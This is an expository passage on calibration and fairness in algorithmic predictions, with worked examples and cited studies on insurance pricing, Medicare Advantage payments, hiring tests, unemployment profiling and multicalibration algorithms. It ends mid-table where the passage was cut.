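A third aim concerns how the insurer arrives at the price. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *What is fair?*, define proxy discrimination as a price that depends on how well permitted facts reveal a protected trait. Let μ(x, d) be the expected claims of a customer with permitted facts x and protected trait d. If the insurer leaves out the trait and predicts claims as accurately as it can, its price is

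Σ_d μ(x, d) × P(d | x).

The second factor is the share of customers with facts x who have trait d, so the model is in effect guessing the trait. Lindholm and colleagues replace that share with the trait's share among all customers:

Σ_d μ(x, d) × P(d).

In one health insurance example, claims rise with age, women aged 20 to 40 cost more because of possible pregnancy, and men cost less at every age. Half the customers are women, and they are ten years younger than the men on average. At age 30, expected claims are 50 for a woman and 20 for a man, in arbitrary units. About 73% of customers that age are women, so a price that ignores sex is about 42. This price partly uses age as a proxy for sex. Removing that effect gives a price of 35, which weights the two sexes equally because half of all customers are women.

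The averages for all ages follow from the same formulas:

| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | 47.5 | 35.0 | 41.2 |
| Average price, sex left out | 39.7 | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Average price, proxy effect removed | 36.2 | 43.0 | 39.6 |

Women cost more to insure than men but pay less on average, because the price still reflects age but not sex. Removing the proxy effect widens the gap between women's claims and their premiums. It also leaves the insurer about 4% short of its total claims, so it would have to raise prices to break even.

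Lindholm and colleagues prove that a price free of proxy effects need not satisfy any of the usual group standards, including sufficiency and equal prices across groups. They also construct a price that has the same distribution in every group but still contains a proxy effect. They doubt that equal prices across groups would work as a market-wide rule, because insurers with different mixes of customers would have to adjust the same facts differently, and some methods make that adjustment depend on the customer's protected trait.

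Sufficiency addresses the complaint that some customers get less cover than others for the same money, while removing proxy effects addresses the complaint that a customer pays more because people of the same age are mostly women. If the trait still affects claims after the insurer accounts for everything else it knows, no pricing rule is likely to resolve both complaints.

### Credit-based car insurance scores

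A US government study of car insurance also mainly examined proxy effects. In the mid-1990s, US insurers began using scores that predict claims from a customer's credit file. In 2003 Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, to find out whether the scores acted as a proxy for race. The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) analysed policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001 from five insurers with 27% of the market. The agency added race and ethnicity from Social Security records and the median income of each customer's neighbourhood, then weighted the data to represent car owners nationwide.

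The scores predicted claims. After the FTC controlled for other risk factors such as age and driving history, insurers paid 1.7 times as much in property damage claims for customers in the lowest tenth of scores as for those in the highest tenth. The median Black customer's score was at the 23rd percentile and the median Hispanic customer's at the 32nd. Adding the scores to a model of claims raised average predicted risk by 10% for Black customers and 4.2% for Hispanic customers, and lowered it by 1.6% for White customers and 4.9% for Asian customers.

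The FTC found that the scores predicted claims within every racial and ethnic group, so they were not just a stand-in for race. The pattern was uneven because there were few minority customers.

The scores could still have owed part of their power to race. Suppose Black drivers have more claims for reasons that the model does not capture, such as the roads they use, and also have lower scores. The model will blame some of those extra claims on low scores and overstate the risk of everyone with a low score. To measure this, the FTC refitted the model with race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income included, and then calculated how much the scores alone changed each group's predicted risk:

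| | Change without these controls | Change with these controls | Proxy effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black customers | +10.0% | +8.9% | 1.1 points |
| Hispanic customers | +4.2% | +3.5% | 0.7 points |

By this measure, the proxy effect accounted for about a ninth of the increase for Black customers and a sixth for Hispanic customers. The effect was largest for comprehensive cover, which pays for theft, and absent for property damage. The FTC cautioned that its data measured local theft risk poorly, which may have exaggerated the result for comprehensive cover. The FTC also tried and failed to build a score that predicted claims equally well with smaller racial differences. One attempt used only White customers' data.

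#### Claims per dollar of premium

According to a footnote in the study, for every $100 of premium, insurers paid $62 in claims for White customers, $67 for Asian customers, $80 for Black customers and $81 for Hispanic customers. These figures are more direct evidence on calibration than the small proxy effect, which does not show that premiums were calibrated. By Baumann and Loi's reasoning, White customers seem to have received the least cover for their money.

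However, these averages are for whole groups, not for people who paid the same premium. Fixed costs could also produce some of the gap. If every policy includes $150 for administration, a customer with expected claims of $300 pays $450 and gets 67% back on average, while a customer with expected claims of $600 pays $750 and gets 80% back. But for fixed costs alone to explain the difference between 62% and 80%, Black customers' average claims would have to be about two and a half times White customers'. The FTC's estimates of claims by race, which control for other risk factors, show much smaller differences.

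#### The objections

The FTC announced that its commissioners had voted 4–1 to issue the study, with one dissenting statement. Four advocacy groups rejected it in the Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer and Civil Rights Groups Reject Federal Report on Insurance Credit Scoring* (2007). They objected that the insurance industry had picked the data, and one of their representatives compared this to studying the health effects of tobacco with data chosen by tobacco companies. They also objected that nobody had explained why credit history should predict accidents, and accused the agency of playing down the harm to minorities.

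The complaint about the data is serious, because insurers whose scores worked badly had little reason to take part. The FTC checked its results against an industry-wide database of claims, but only for the same customers, so this could not correct for the choice of insurers. The FTC also cites some outside support, a study by the Texas insurance regulator, which obtained data from six large insurers and also found that customers with lower scores had more claims.

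The FTC said it could not tell why the scores predicted claims. A score can be calibrated even if no one knows why it predicts claims, but the reason matters for fairness. For example, if people with little money file claims for small losses that others pay for themselves, the score may measure poverty more than careless driving.

The policies in the study are more than 25 years old, so its figures may not describe the scores insurers use today. Bakker and colleagues' newer data on credit scores are consistent with the FTC's footnote, since Black borrowers default more often than White borrowers with the same score. But those data are about loans, and a score can have different errors when it predicts accidents.

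### Payments to Medicare Advantage plans

The US government pays most of the price of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. More than half of the people in Medicare belong to private Medicare Advantage plans, which account for over $450 billion in annual spending, according to *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (Reitsma, McGuire and Rose, 2025). The government pays each plan a fixed amount per member, set by a formula that predicts the member's medical costs from age, sex and the conditions that doctors diagnosed in the previous year. The government fits the formula to spending in traditional Medicare, where it pays for each service.

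If the formula underpredicts a group's costs, plans lose money on that group. Zink and Rose (2020) point out in *Fair regression for health care spending* that this gives plans a reason to design their benefits so that people in that group enrol elsewhere.

The usual check is the predictive ratio of a group's predicted costs to its actual costs. The consultancy Avalere's *Assessing the MA Risk-Adjustment Model's Accuracy Among Subpopulations* calculated these ratios from traditional Medicare claims in 2018 and 2019, using the version of the formula that set payments for 2023:

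| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander | American Indian or Alaska Native |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.25 | 0.93 |
| With congestive heart failure | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.09 | 0.94 |
| With chronic obstructive lung disease | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| With diabetes with complications | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.15 | 0.91 |

For Black members as a whole the formula is almost exactly right, but it underpredicts their costs for eight of the ten most common conditions.

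#### When the error changes sign

Both can be true because the direction of the error depends on how many conditions a member has. Avalere found that the formula overpredicts costs for Black and Hispanic members with up to four conditions and underpredicts them for those with five or more. The pattern is reversed for White members.

The following invented figures for 1,000 Black members show how the errors can cancel:

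| Conditions | Members | Payment per member | Cost per member | Predictive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four | 900 | $7,000 | $6,500 | 1.08 |
| Five or more | 100 | $30,000 | $34,500 | 0.87 |
| All | 1,000 | $9,300 | $9,300 | 1.00 |

A plan that enrolled all 1,000 would break even. But it would gain $500 on each healthier member and lose $4,500 on each sicker one, so it would have a reason to attract healthier people and deter sicker ones.

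Avalere suggests the pattern may come from a 2016 law that led the formula to add money based on how many conditions a member has. That could explain why the formula overpredicts costs for White members with many conditions, but it does not explain why the formula underpredicts costs for Black and Hispanic members, who get the same addition. The government has since revised the formula, which could have changed these ratios.

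#### Why past spending may be the wrong target

In *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (2025), Reitsma, McGuire and Rose argue for moving most groups' ratios further from 1, though a natural repair would be to bring every ratio to 1. Their main analysis covers 4.4 million people aged 65 or over in traditional Medicare who were not also on Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes. They approximated the government's formula, using diagnoses from 2018 to predict spending in 2019.

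On average, the formula overpredicted spending by $691 for Black beneficiaries and $1,088 for Hispanic beneficiaries. The figure for Black beneficiaries implies a predictive ratio of 1.09, compared with Avalere's 1.01. One likely reason for the difference is that Avalere included people on Medicaid and found lower ratios for Black people in that group.

Calibrating the formula to past spending would therefore cut payments for most minority groups. Reitsma and colleagues think this would be a mistake because these groups probably spent less because of barriers to care, not better health. The hospital software had the same wrong-outcome problem, since it predicted costs when doctors needed to know who was ill.

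To estimate what minority beneficiaries would have spent with the same access to care, Reitsma and colleagues fitted a model to White beneficiaries only. It predicted spending from age, sex, county, the number of diagnosed conditions, and whether the person first joined Medicare because of a disability. They applied it to the other groups and used the results as payment targets. The ratios below follow from their figures:

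| Group | Average past spending | Formula's error | Extra payment to reach target | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $7,734 | +$691 | $518 | 1.09 | 1.16 |
| Hispanic | $6,550 | +$1,088 | $513 | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | $5,868 | +$1,513 | $604 | 1.26 | 1.36 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | $9,043 | −$448 | $300 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

They also tested a simpler target, which added $417 for every member of these groups, or 5% of average spending.

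They compared two ways of reaching the targets without raising total spending. One adds a fixed amount for each member of a minority group and subtracts a fixed amount, about $68 a year, for each White member. The other, constrained regression, refits the formula so that each group's average payment meets its target. The new formula pays more for conditions that are common in minority groups and less for others, so a plan also receives more for a White member with one of those conditions. The government would need data on race to fit the formula, but not to calculate each person's payment. The Netherlands already uses constrained regression to set payments for people with several chronic illnesses.

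Neither method made the formula noticeably less accurate. The original explained 12.7% of the variation in spending, and the alternatives explained 12.6% or 12.7%. This shows the change is feasible, but not that the new payments are right, because individual spending varies so much (standard deviation $18,581) that moving a group's payments by a few hundred dollars in either direction hardly affects the fit.

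The case for the targets depends on whether White beneficiaries' spending is a good measure of what others need. That spending may be too low a standard if doctors miss more illness in minority patients, since the model counts only diagnosed conditions. It may be too high if some of it pays for care that does little good. Reitsma and colleagues present the targets as illustrations and say policymakers should set the real ones after wide consultation.

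Higher payments would give plans a reason to recruit members of these groups, but the plans could keep the money as profit instead of spending it on care. Reitsma and colleagues did not study how plans would respond, and they argue that the government would need other measures to make sure the money reached patients.

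## Hiring tests and predictions of unemployment

Employers test applicants to predict how well each would do the job. The usual proxy for job performance is a supervisor's rating, which exists only for applicants who were hired. Despite these limits, psychologists have compared test scores with later performance by group since the 1960s. They call it differential prediction when the same score predicts different performance in different groups.

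### Cleary's test

Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased for a group if its predictions are consistently too high or too low for the group's members. Psychologists look for such errors with a standard regression method, which came from research on college admissions and which they credit to Cleary (1968).

Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010), in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, set out the steps. Let Y be performance and X the test score, and let G be 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A. The analyst fits three models:

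1. Y = b0 + b1X
2. Y = b0 + b1X + b2G
3. Y = b0 + b1X + b2G + b3(X × G)

If model 3 explains significantly more of the variation in performance than model 1, the test predicts performance differently for the two groups. Comparing model 3 with model 2 shows whether the slopes differ, meaning that an extra point on the test goes with a larger gain in performance in one group. Comparing model 2 with model 1 shows whether the intercepts differ, meaning that one group performs better by the same amount at every score. The method checks sufficiency, assuming that the relationship between test scores and performance is linear in each group.

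Suppose an employer tests 800 workers from group A and 200 from group B, with the same spread of scores in both. Performance, rated out of 100, averages 20 + 0.5X in group A and 15 + 0.5X in group B. The line fitted to everyone is 19 + 0.5X:

| Test score | Performance predicted by common line | Actual average, A | Actual average, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 39 | 40 | 35 |
| 60 | 49 | 50 | 45 |
| 80 | 59 | 60 | 55 |

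The common line overpredicts performance by four points in group B and underpredicts it by one in group A. In model 3, b2 is −5 and b3 is zero. If the employer hires everyone who scores at least 60, members of B at the cutoff will perform at 45. The employer will reject members of A who scored 50, although they would have performed equally well.

Now suppose that performance in group B averages 5 + 0.75X. The two groups perform equally well at a score of 60, but B does five points worse than A at a score of 40 and five points better at 80. The difference in slopes, b3, is 0.25, and the difference in intercepts, b2, is −15. Because b2 describes the gap between people who score zero, it is a poor summary when slopes differ. The analyst has to compare the lines at the scores that decide who gets the job.

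### Overprediction for Black test-takers

Cleary studied Black and White students at three US colleges. At the two eastern colleges, the groups' regression lines did not differ significantly. At the third, a single line fitted to both groups overpredicted Black students' grades.

Research on hiring has mostly produced consistent results. According to Aguinis and colleagues, personnel psychologists had come to agree that the regression lines relating test scores to job performance rarely differ in slope between groups, and that where the intercepts differ, a common line usually overpredicts the minority's performance. Studies of Latino workers in the United States, ethnic minorities in the Netherlands, immigrants in Israel and Black people in South Africa had reached similar conclusions. US credit scores make a comparable error by understating the risk of Black borrowers relative to White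 borrowers with the same score.

Whether a test overpredicts depends on three quantities. Let d_x be the gap between two groups' average test scores and d_y the gap between their average performance, both in standard deviations. Let r be the correlation between score and performance within each group. The higher-scoring group's line predicts a performance gap of r × d_x, so it overpredicts the other group's performance by

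d_y − r × d_x.

If one group scores 1 standard deviation lower than another on a hiring test and performs 0.4 standard deviations lower on the job, and the correlation (r) between scores and performance is 0.3, the test overpredicts the lower-scoring group's performance by 0.1 standard deviations. If r is 0.5, the test underpredicts it by the same amount.

Capable applicants from the lower-scoring group can still have a grievance when the test overpredicts their group's performance. Among people who perform equally well, the groups' average scores differ by d_x − r × d_y, where d_x is the gap between the groups in average score, d_y is the gap in average performance, and r is the correlation between score and performance within each group. With r at 0.3, the difference is 0.88 standard deviations. Similarly, credit scores overpredict repayment by Black borrowers as a group, yet Black borrowers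 who repay have lower average scores than White borrowers who repay.

### The dispute over the statistics

Aguinis and colleagues challenged the consensus with simulations of more than three million combinations of sample sizes, measurement errors and group differences. They argued that most studies were too small to detect differences in slope between groups, and that statistical artefacts could produce intercept differences that seem to favour minorities.

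Studies of hiring tests had small samples. Aguinis and colleagues cite reviews in which the median sample was 68 people in 1954–1969 and 113 in 1983–1994. If a study has 100 workers and 20 belong to a minority, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in performance between the groups at the same score only if that difference is at least about 0.7 standard deviations.

Even large samples can be inadequate. Aguinis and colleagues re-examined a 1999 study by Rotundo and Sackett, which found no difference in slopes between Black and White workers:

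| White workers | Black workers | Correlation of score and rating, White / Black | Chance of detecting a slope difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,020 | 1,212 | 0.15 / 0.10 | 10% |
| 17,020 | 6,296 | 0.15 / 0.14 | 5% |

Raising the first figure to 80% would have required, for example, 90,000 White and 32,000 Black workers and much more reliable ratings.

The second figure is low mainly because the observed slopes were almost identical, leaving little difference to detect, so it is less damaging than it looks. The reported correlations and spreads imply slopes of about 0.158 for White workers and 0.161 for Black workers, with a margin of error of about 0.03 on the difference. These estimates rule out a large difference in the observed slopes, but measurement error and selection could hide a difference in the true ones. In the smaller sample, the slope for Black workers could be anywhere from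 a third of the slope for White workers to about 1.2 times that slope.

A noisy test can produce different intercepts for two groups even if ability affects performance equally in both, just as noisy credit files can create miscalibration. Suppose 80% of the variation in scores within each group reflects real ability, and the groups' averages are 10 points apart. People with the same score then differ in average ability by 0.2 × 10, or two points. If each point of ability adds half a point of performance, predictions based on the higher-scoring group's results will overpredict the lower-scoring group's performance by one point. A psychologist studying whether ability matters equally in both groups can treat this difference as an artefact of the noise, but an employer who has only the noisy score will still overpredict the lower-scoring group's performance.

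#### Later re-analyses

Berry and Zhao (2015), in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*, calculated the difference between the groups' regression lines without using the disputed intercept test. They used pooled estimates of quantities like those in the formula above, corrected for statistical artefacts. Cognitive ability tests still typically overpredicted Black workers' performance, in both simple and complex jobs and whether or not the groups' slopes differed. This finding depends on the pooled estimates rather than the intercept test.

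Estimates for Hispanic workers show how much those inputs matter. One set implied that tests underpredict Hispanic workers' performance by 0.21 standard deviations. When researchers instead took all three quantities from the same 119 studies, they found overprediction of 0.04 to 0.20, depending on the corrections they made.

Estimates of the correlation r have also changed. HumRRO's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* describes a paper in which Sackett, Zhang, Berry and colleagues concluded that earlier research had overcorrected for range restriction, the narrower spread of scores among people who were hired. Overcorrection makes tests look more predictive than they are. By the formula, a lower r means more overprediction if the two gaps stay the same. A notice to management researchers, *Article in JAP challenging the "historical finding" of no test bias* (2023),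 announced another paper in which Aguinis and Culpepper dispute the consensus.

### Limits of the performance data

Re-analysing test scores cannot correct a biased measure of performance. If supervisors rate members of group B five points too low for the same work, their bias accounts for the whole five-point difference in the first example, and the test is equally accurate for both groups. In validation data for the General Aptitude Test Battery, a US government test, Black workers received lower ratings than White workers, but the difference largely disappeared after researchers controlled for ability, education and experience. This is evidence against a large bias in those ratings, but it does not rule one out, because bias could also have affected who gained experience.

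Objective measures of job performance do not depend on a supervisor's judgement. *Underprediction of performance for US minorities using cognitive ability measures* used such measures for 972 workers at a garment manufacturer. Ability and performance were more strongly correlated among Black workers than among White workers, and a common cutoff underpredicted Black applicants' performance. A result from one company cannot overturn decades of research, but it is a reason to take bias in supervisors' ratings seriously.

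Random errors in ratings do less harm, because they make a difference between groups harder to detect but don't move either group's line up or down. Aguinis and colleagues assumed a reliability of 0.52, which means that nearly half the variation in supervisors' ratings is error.

Employers also face the problem of selective labels, since they see performance only for the people they hire. If an employer hires strictly by test score, the regression lines stay in the right place, although the missing low scores make their slopes harder to estimate. Interviews, however, can distort the comparison between groups. Suppose half of the applicants with a score of 60 in each group would perform at 40 and half at 60. After interviews, the employer hires all of them from group A but only those who would perform at 60 from group B. Those hired from B average 60 and those from A average 50, so the test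 appears to underpredict B's performance, although it is right for applicants. If the employer were more selective with group A instead, the test would appear to overpredict B's performance. To tell these cases apart, the analyst needs to know what the employer considered besides the test.

### Hiring software

Employers also use software to rank résumés and match candidates with vacancies. Audits of this software mostly measure selection rates, as New York City's audit law requires. They usually report the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software recommends 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.75.

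The ratio of selection rates leaves out job performance, so it cannot reveal miscalibration. A program that recommends 30% of each sex has a perfect ratio of 1, but it ranks women too low if 75% of women and 60% of men with a score of 70 would do the job well. Another program could have a ratio of 0.75 and be calibrated for both sexes.

Studies of job matching have a similar limitation. DutchNews' *Algorithms discriminate because people do, jobs agency finds* (2022) reports on research by Radboud University for a Dutch jobs website, in which AI matched 9,000 anonymous CVs with 12 million job descriptions. The software matched women with significantly lower-paid jobs and steered both sexes towards traditionally male or female sectors. These results show which jobs the software suggested but not how well the candidates would have done them.

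Some employers now use a large language model to score résumés against a job description. Researchers can test such a model by changing only the name on a résumé. If the score changes, the model is responding to the name, and perhaps to the sex or ethnicity it suggests. Even if the score stays the same, the model may mark candidates down for a career break, which is more common among mothers. Only performance data can show whether career breaks predict worse work. As with a credit score, an auditor can check a score of 85 out of 100 for sufficiency but not for calibration.

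Studies that compare such scores with later job performance by group are scarce, mostly for practical reasons. The software company has the scores, the employer has the performance ratings, and neither may know the applicants' race. Ratings can take a year to arrive, by which time the software company may have replaced the model. Employers may also fear that the results would help rejected applicants sue them.

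Sample size is a further obstacle. Suppose a fifth of an employer's workers belong to a minority, and the groups' performance differs by 0.2 standard deviations at the same score. The employer would need ratings for about 1,200 workers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it hires 2% of applicants, it would have to score about 61,000 people. Employers could pool their data, but they would first have to agree on a common measure of performance.

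### Predicting long-term unemployment

Public employment offices can follow everyone who registers with them, so they avoid much of the selection problem. Many predict who will be out of work for a long time, a practice known as profiling. Germany counts unemployment as long-term after a year. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) used German records of 553,980 spells of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015, and about 15% of them lasted that long.

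#### What a high risk score brings

A score that is too high for a group can help or harm its members, depending on what the office does with it:

| Policy | Risk score too high for a group | Risk score too low for a group |
|---|---|---|
| Help those at highest risk | Members get places that others needed more | Members miss help they needed |
| Help those at medium risk | High-risk members can lose help, and low-risk members can gain it | Low-risk members can lose help, and high-risk members can gain it |
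| Impose duties on those at highest risk | Members face duties they could have avoided | Members avoid duties that apply to others |

Suppose an office helps people whose predicted risk is between 20% and 60%, and its model overstates one group's risk by 10 points. A member of that group with a true risk of 55% scores 65% and loses help, while a member with a true risk of 15% scores 25% and gains it. The effect on the group depends on how many members are near each cutoff.

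US states have combined help for unemployed people with obligations since the 1990s. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2021) describes a programme in which states predict who will use up their unemployment benefits and require those people to attend workshops. In slides included in Maynooth University's *Digitalisation in Public Employment and Guidance Services*, Struyven likewise links how much discrimination matters to whether an employment office supports jobseekers or monitors them.

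#### Germany

German caseworkers make most of these assessments themselves. To see how statistical models would make them, Kern and colleagues trained several on employment records from 2010 to 2015 and tested them on 89,710 spells of unemployment that began in 2016. The models did not use sex or nationality.

The best model used boosted decision trees. Of the 10% of cases with the highest predicted risk, 37% became long-term unemployed, compared with 13% of all cases. But this group included only 29% of the people who became long-term unemployed. Expanding it to the top quarter would have included 58% of them, but would also have given more places to people who found work sooner.

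The choice of whom to help had a large effect on who would be eligible. The table gives differences in percentage points:

| | Women compared with men | Non-Germans compared with Germans |
|---|---|---|
| Actual long-term unemployment | +1 | −2 |
| Eligible if the riskiest 10% get help | +3 | −6 |
| Eligible if the riskiest 25% get help | +7 | −12 |
| Eligible if the middle 50% get help | −3 | +23 |

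*When Small Decisions Have Big Impact* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to error rates. The models were about as accurate for women as for people overall, but less accurate for non-Germans, especially non-German men. If the office helped people at high risk, it would miss a larger share of the non-Germans who became long-term unemployed than of the Germans who did, but if it helped people at medium risk, it would miss a smaller share.

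Kern and colleagues attribute the differences in eligibility to systematic prediction error, but they did not measure calibration, and calibrated scores could produce the same pattern. Suppose every non-German has a score of 15%, while two-thirds of Germans have a score of 5% and the rest 35%. Both groups average 15%, and the scores could be calibrated in both. An office that helps people with scores above 25% would choose a third of the Germans and no non-Germans. An office that helps people with scores between 10% and 30% would choose all the non-Germans and no Germans.

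Another weakness of the records is that a recorded spell of unemployment can end either because someone finds work or because they stop contacting the office. If non-Germans are more likely than Germans to stop contacting the office while still out of work, the data understate their long-term unemployment, and a model trained on the data will underestimate it too.

#### Austria

The Austrian employment service planned to concentrate its help on jobseekers with medium prospects. Its model, AMAS, predicted each person's chance of finding work. People with more than a 66% chance of working at least 90 days in the next seven months formed the top group, which was to get less help. Those with less than a 25% chance of working at least 180 days within two years went to outside providers. Critics objected that the published version of the main model lowered the scores of women and people from outside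 the EU. It also lowered scores for care duties, but only for women.

Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, rebuilt the variant for young adults and applied it to 678 jobseekers under 25 in Vienna, holding back 30% of them as a test set. The model misclassified a third of the test set. Only half of the people it placed in the top group there found work by the model's definition, but more than 66% would have if its scores had been calibrated. The reported error rates imply that this group contained only about 20 people, but the model performed similarly on all 678, which would put about 65 in the top group. The shortfall is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and the model probably overstated these people's prospects.

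The errors also differed by sex. Among jobseekers who did not find work, the share whom the model wrongly placed in the top group was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men. Those women would have lost help they needed. Among jobseekers who did find work, the model underestimated men's prospects more often than women's, so men would more often have received help they did not need. Women in the sample found work more often than men, which accounts for part of the difference in their scores.

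AMAS is no longer in use. The data protection authority stopped it in August 2020, before its planned national launch. On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled in the employment service's favour, noting that advisers could override the model. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service had to delete everything connected with AMAS in 2020, and that its head, Johannes Kopf, has ruled out reviving it. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), however, describes the ruling as supporting the tool's continued use.

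#### Flanders

In Flanders, Belgium, the employment service uses a model to predict whether jobseekers will be unemployed for more than six months. Desiere and Struyven (2020), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers*, compared it with simpler rules. With the model set for maximum accuracy, among jobseekers who eventually found work, those of foreign origin were 2.6 times as likely as others to have been rated high-risk. Kern and colleagues explain that the model does not use origin directly but does use closely related facts, such as language skills. The model was more accurate than a simple rule, but the difference in error rates between the two groups was also larger.

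Chouldechova's identity implies that base rates of 30% and 53% would be enough to produce this ratio, even if a high-risk rating were equally reliable in both groups and the model missed the same share of people who became long-term unemployed in each. The ratio therefore does not show that the model overstates the risk of people of foreign origin. False alarms help the jobseekers concerned if a high-risk rating brings useful training, but burden them if it brings closer monitoring.

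## What correction by group achieves on tabular data

An analyst who finds that a model's scores are miscalibrated for a group can correct them without rebuilding the model, by comparing the scores with outcomes in each group and adjusting the scores to match. On public datasets, these corrections help badly calibrated models a lot and well-calibrated models much less. The main exception is a dataset of mortgage applications, which records whether the lender approved the loan rather than whether the borrower repaid it.

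### A separate curve for each group

The simplest correction is a curve for each group that converts old scores into new ones. The analyst fits each curve to members of the group who were not in the model's training data, then applies it to later applicants from the same group.

Platt scaling adjusts scores with the log-odds line that defines the calibration intercept and slope. In the earlier example, members of group B with scores of 5%, 15% and 31% defaulted at rates of 8%, 15% and 25%. A line with an intercept of −0.61 and a slope of 0.63 changes their scores to about 7.9%, 15.5% and 24.7%. Isotonic regression would match the three rates exactly, because it can fit any non-decreasing pattern.

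The flexibility of isotonic regression is risky in a small group. If only 100 members had a score of 5% and their true risk was 8%, about 3 to 13 of them might default. Isotonic regression could then change their score to as little as 3% or as much as 13%, and a lender with a 10% cutoff would approve or refuse all of them by chance.

Separate curves don't change the order of people within a group, except by creating ties, so they don't help a lender tell good borrowers from bad ones in that group. They also work only if each person belongs to one group. A Black woman would get one score from the curve for Black borrowers and another from the curve for women. A curve for every combination of traits would avoid the conflict, but many combinations would have too few people to fit one.

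### Shifting scores group by group

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed an algorithm for overlapping groups in 2018, in the paper that introduced multicalibration. The analyst lists the groups, divides the scores into ranges and chooses a tolerance. The algorithm then works in a loop:

1. Compare the average score with the average outcome for each group in each score range.
2. Find a group and range where the difference exceeds the tolerance, and shift the scores of everyone in it by that difference.
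3. Repeat until no difference exceeds the tolerance.

Suppose 4,000 borrowers all have a score of 10%. The list of groups contains men, women, Black borrowers and White borrowers, the score ranges are ten percentage points wide, and the tolerance is two points. Each row of the table describes 1,000 people:

| | Actual default rate | Original score | After first shift | After second shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
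| White men | 8% | 10% | 10% | 7.5% |
| White women | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Black men | 12% | 10% | 15% | 12.5% |
| Black women | 18% | 10% | 15% | 15% |

The largest error at the start is for Black borrowers, whose scores are five points too low on average. Raising them by five points makes men's scores, which had been right on average, 2.5 points too high, so the algorithm lowers men's scores. Every listed group is then within two points of its actual rate in every range, and the algorithm stops. Black women's scores are still three points too low, because the list did not include them as a group.

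The loop must end because each shift lowers the average squared error, which cannot fall below zero. The reduction equals the share of people shifted times the square of the shift, so the first shift here lowers the error by 0.5 × 0.05², or 0.00125. But this argument covers only the people whose outcomes the algorithm used, and the corrected scores may still be wrong for new applicants.

### Feeding the prediction back into boosted trees

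MCGrad, which Tax and colleagues developed at Meta, does not need a list of groups. The analyst only chooses which features it may use. It has five steps:

1. Set aside part of the data for validation.
2. Add the model's current prediction to the features as an extra column.
3. Fit boosted decision trees that adjust the prediction, and rescale the result slightly.
4. Put the new prediction in the extra column and repeat, until the prediction loss on the validation data rises.
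5. Refit on all the data, using the number of rounds that worked best.

With the extra column, a tree can isolate, for example, people under 30 with scores between 5% and 10%, and correct their scores together. One round may not be enough, because a correction moves people into new score ranges where other errors can appear. When Tax and colleagues allowed only one round, the multicalibration error more than doubled on 6 of their 11 datasets.

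If even the first round raises the validation loss, MCGrad keeps the original model. This protects overall performance but not every group, since a change that helps the majority can lower the total loss while making a small group's scores worse.

A second safeguard sets a minimum for the sum of f(1 − f) over the people in each leaf of a tree, where f is the predicted risk. With a minimum of 20, a leaf needs about 220 borrowers at a 10% risk or about 2,000 at a 1% risk. This stops the trees from fitting chance patterns, but it also prevents them from isolating smaller groups.

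### Why correction needs data of its own

A flexible model often fits its training data so closely that its scores look calibrated there for every group. A correction algorithm run on that data would have nothing to fix, even if the scores were wrong for new applicants. The analyst therefore has to hold back some data for the correction, which leaves less data for training the original model.

Even a large dataset can leave little data for correcting predictions for a small group. Hansen and colleagues used records of 30,000 credit-card clients, 18,000 of them for training. Holding back a fifth of the training data would leave 3,600 people for correction. About 27 of them would belong to the smallest group examined, married people over 60, and about seven of those 27 would have defaulted. The algorithm would then have to divide the 27 people by score range.

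The correction also needs more data when the tolerance α, the permitted error, is smaller. For Hébert-Johnson's algorithm, the usual guarantee for new data requires a sample that grows as 1/α⁴, so halving α requires 16 times as many people.

Hansen and colleagues tested whether analysts could use the training data twice instead of holding some back. On the mortgage data, this worked about as well for nearly all models. On the card data, it raised the error in the worst-calibrated group by 5 to 10 percentage points for many models.

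*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* sorted people in a widely used census dataset into sets with identical recorded facts and found that 37% of non-White people were in sets of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of White people. Corrections for finely defined groups would therefore rest on much less evidence for non-White people.

### The main benchmark

Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 trained models. They used five tabular datasets:

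| Dataset | Records | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California census records, 2018 | 195,665 | Income above $50,000 |
| Texas mortgage applications, 2017 | 114,185 | Lender approved the application |
| Portuguese bank's marketing calls | 45,211 | Client took out a term deposit |
| Taiwanese credit-card clients | 30,000 | Default |
| US medical survey | 11,079 | At least ten medical visits |

They compared uncorrected models with models corrected by a single recalibration curve for everyone and models corrected by multicalibration. For multicalibration, they used either Hébert-Johnson's algorithm or a newer family of methods from Haghtalab and colleagues. They did not test separate curves for each group. Their main measure was worst-group error, the highest smoothed calibration error (smECE) in any listed group.

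For models that were already well calibrated overall, multicalibration reduced worst-group error by between zero and about one percentage point on the census, marketing and card data. On the medical data, it made no statistically significant difference. On the mortgage data, the reduction was roughly three to seven points. The table gives worst-group error in percentage points for the two lending datasets:

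| Data and model | No correction | One isotonic curve for everyone | Hébert-Johnson's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
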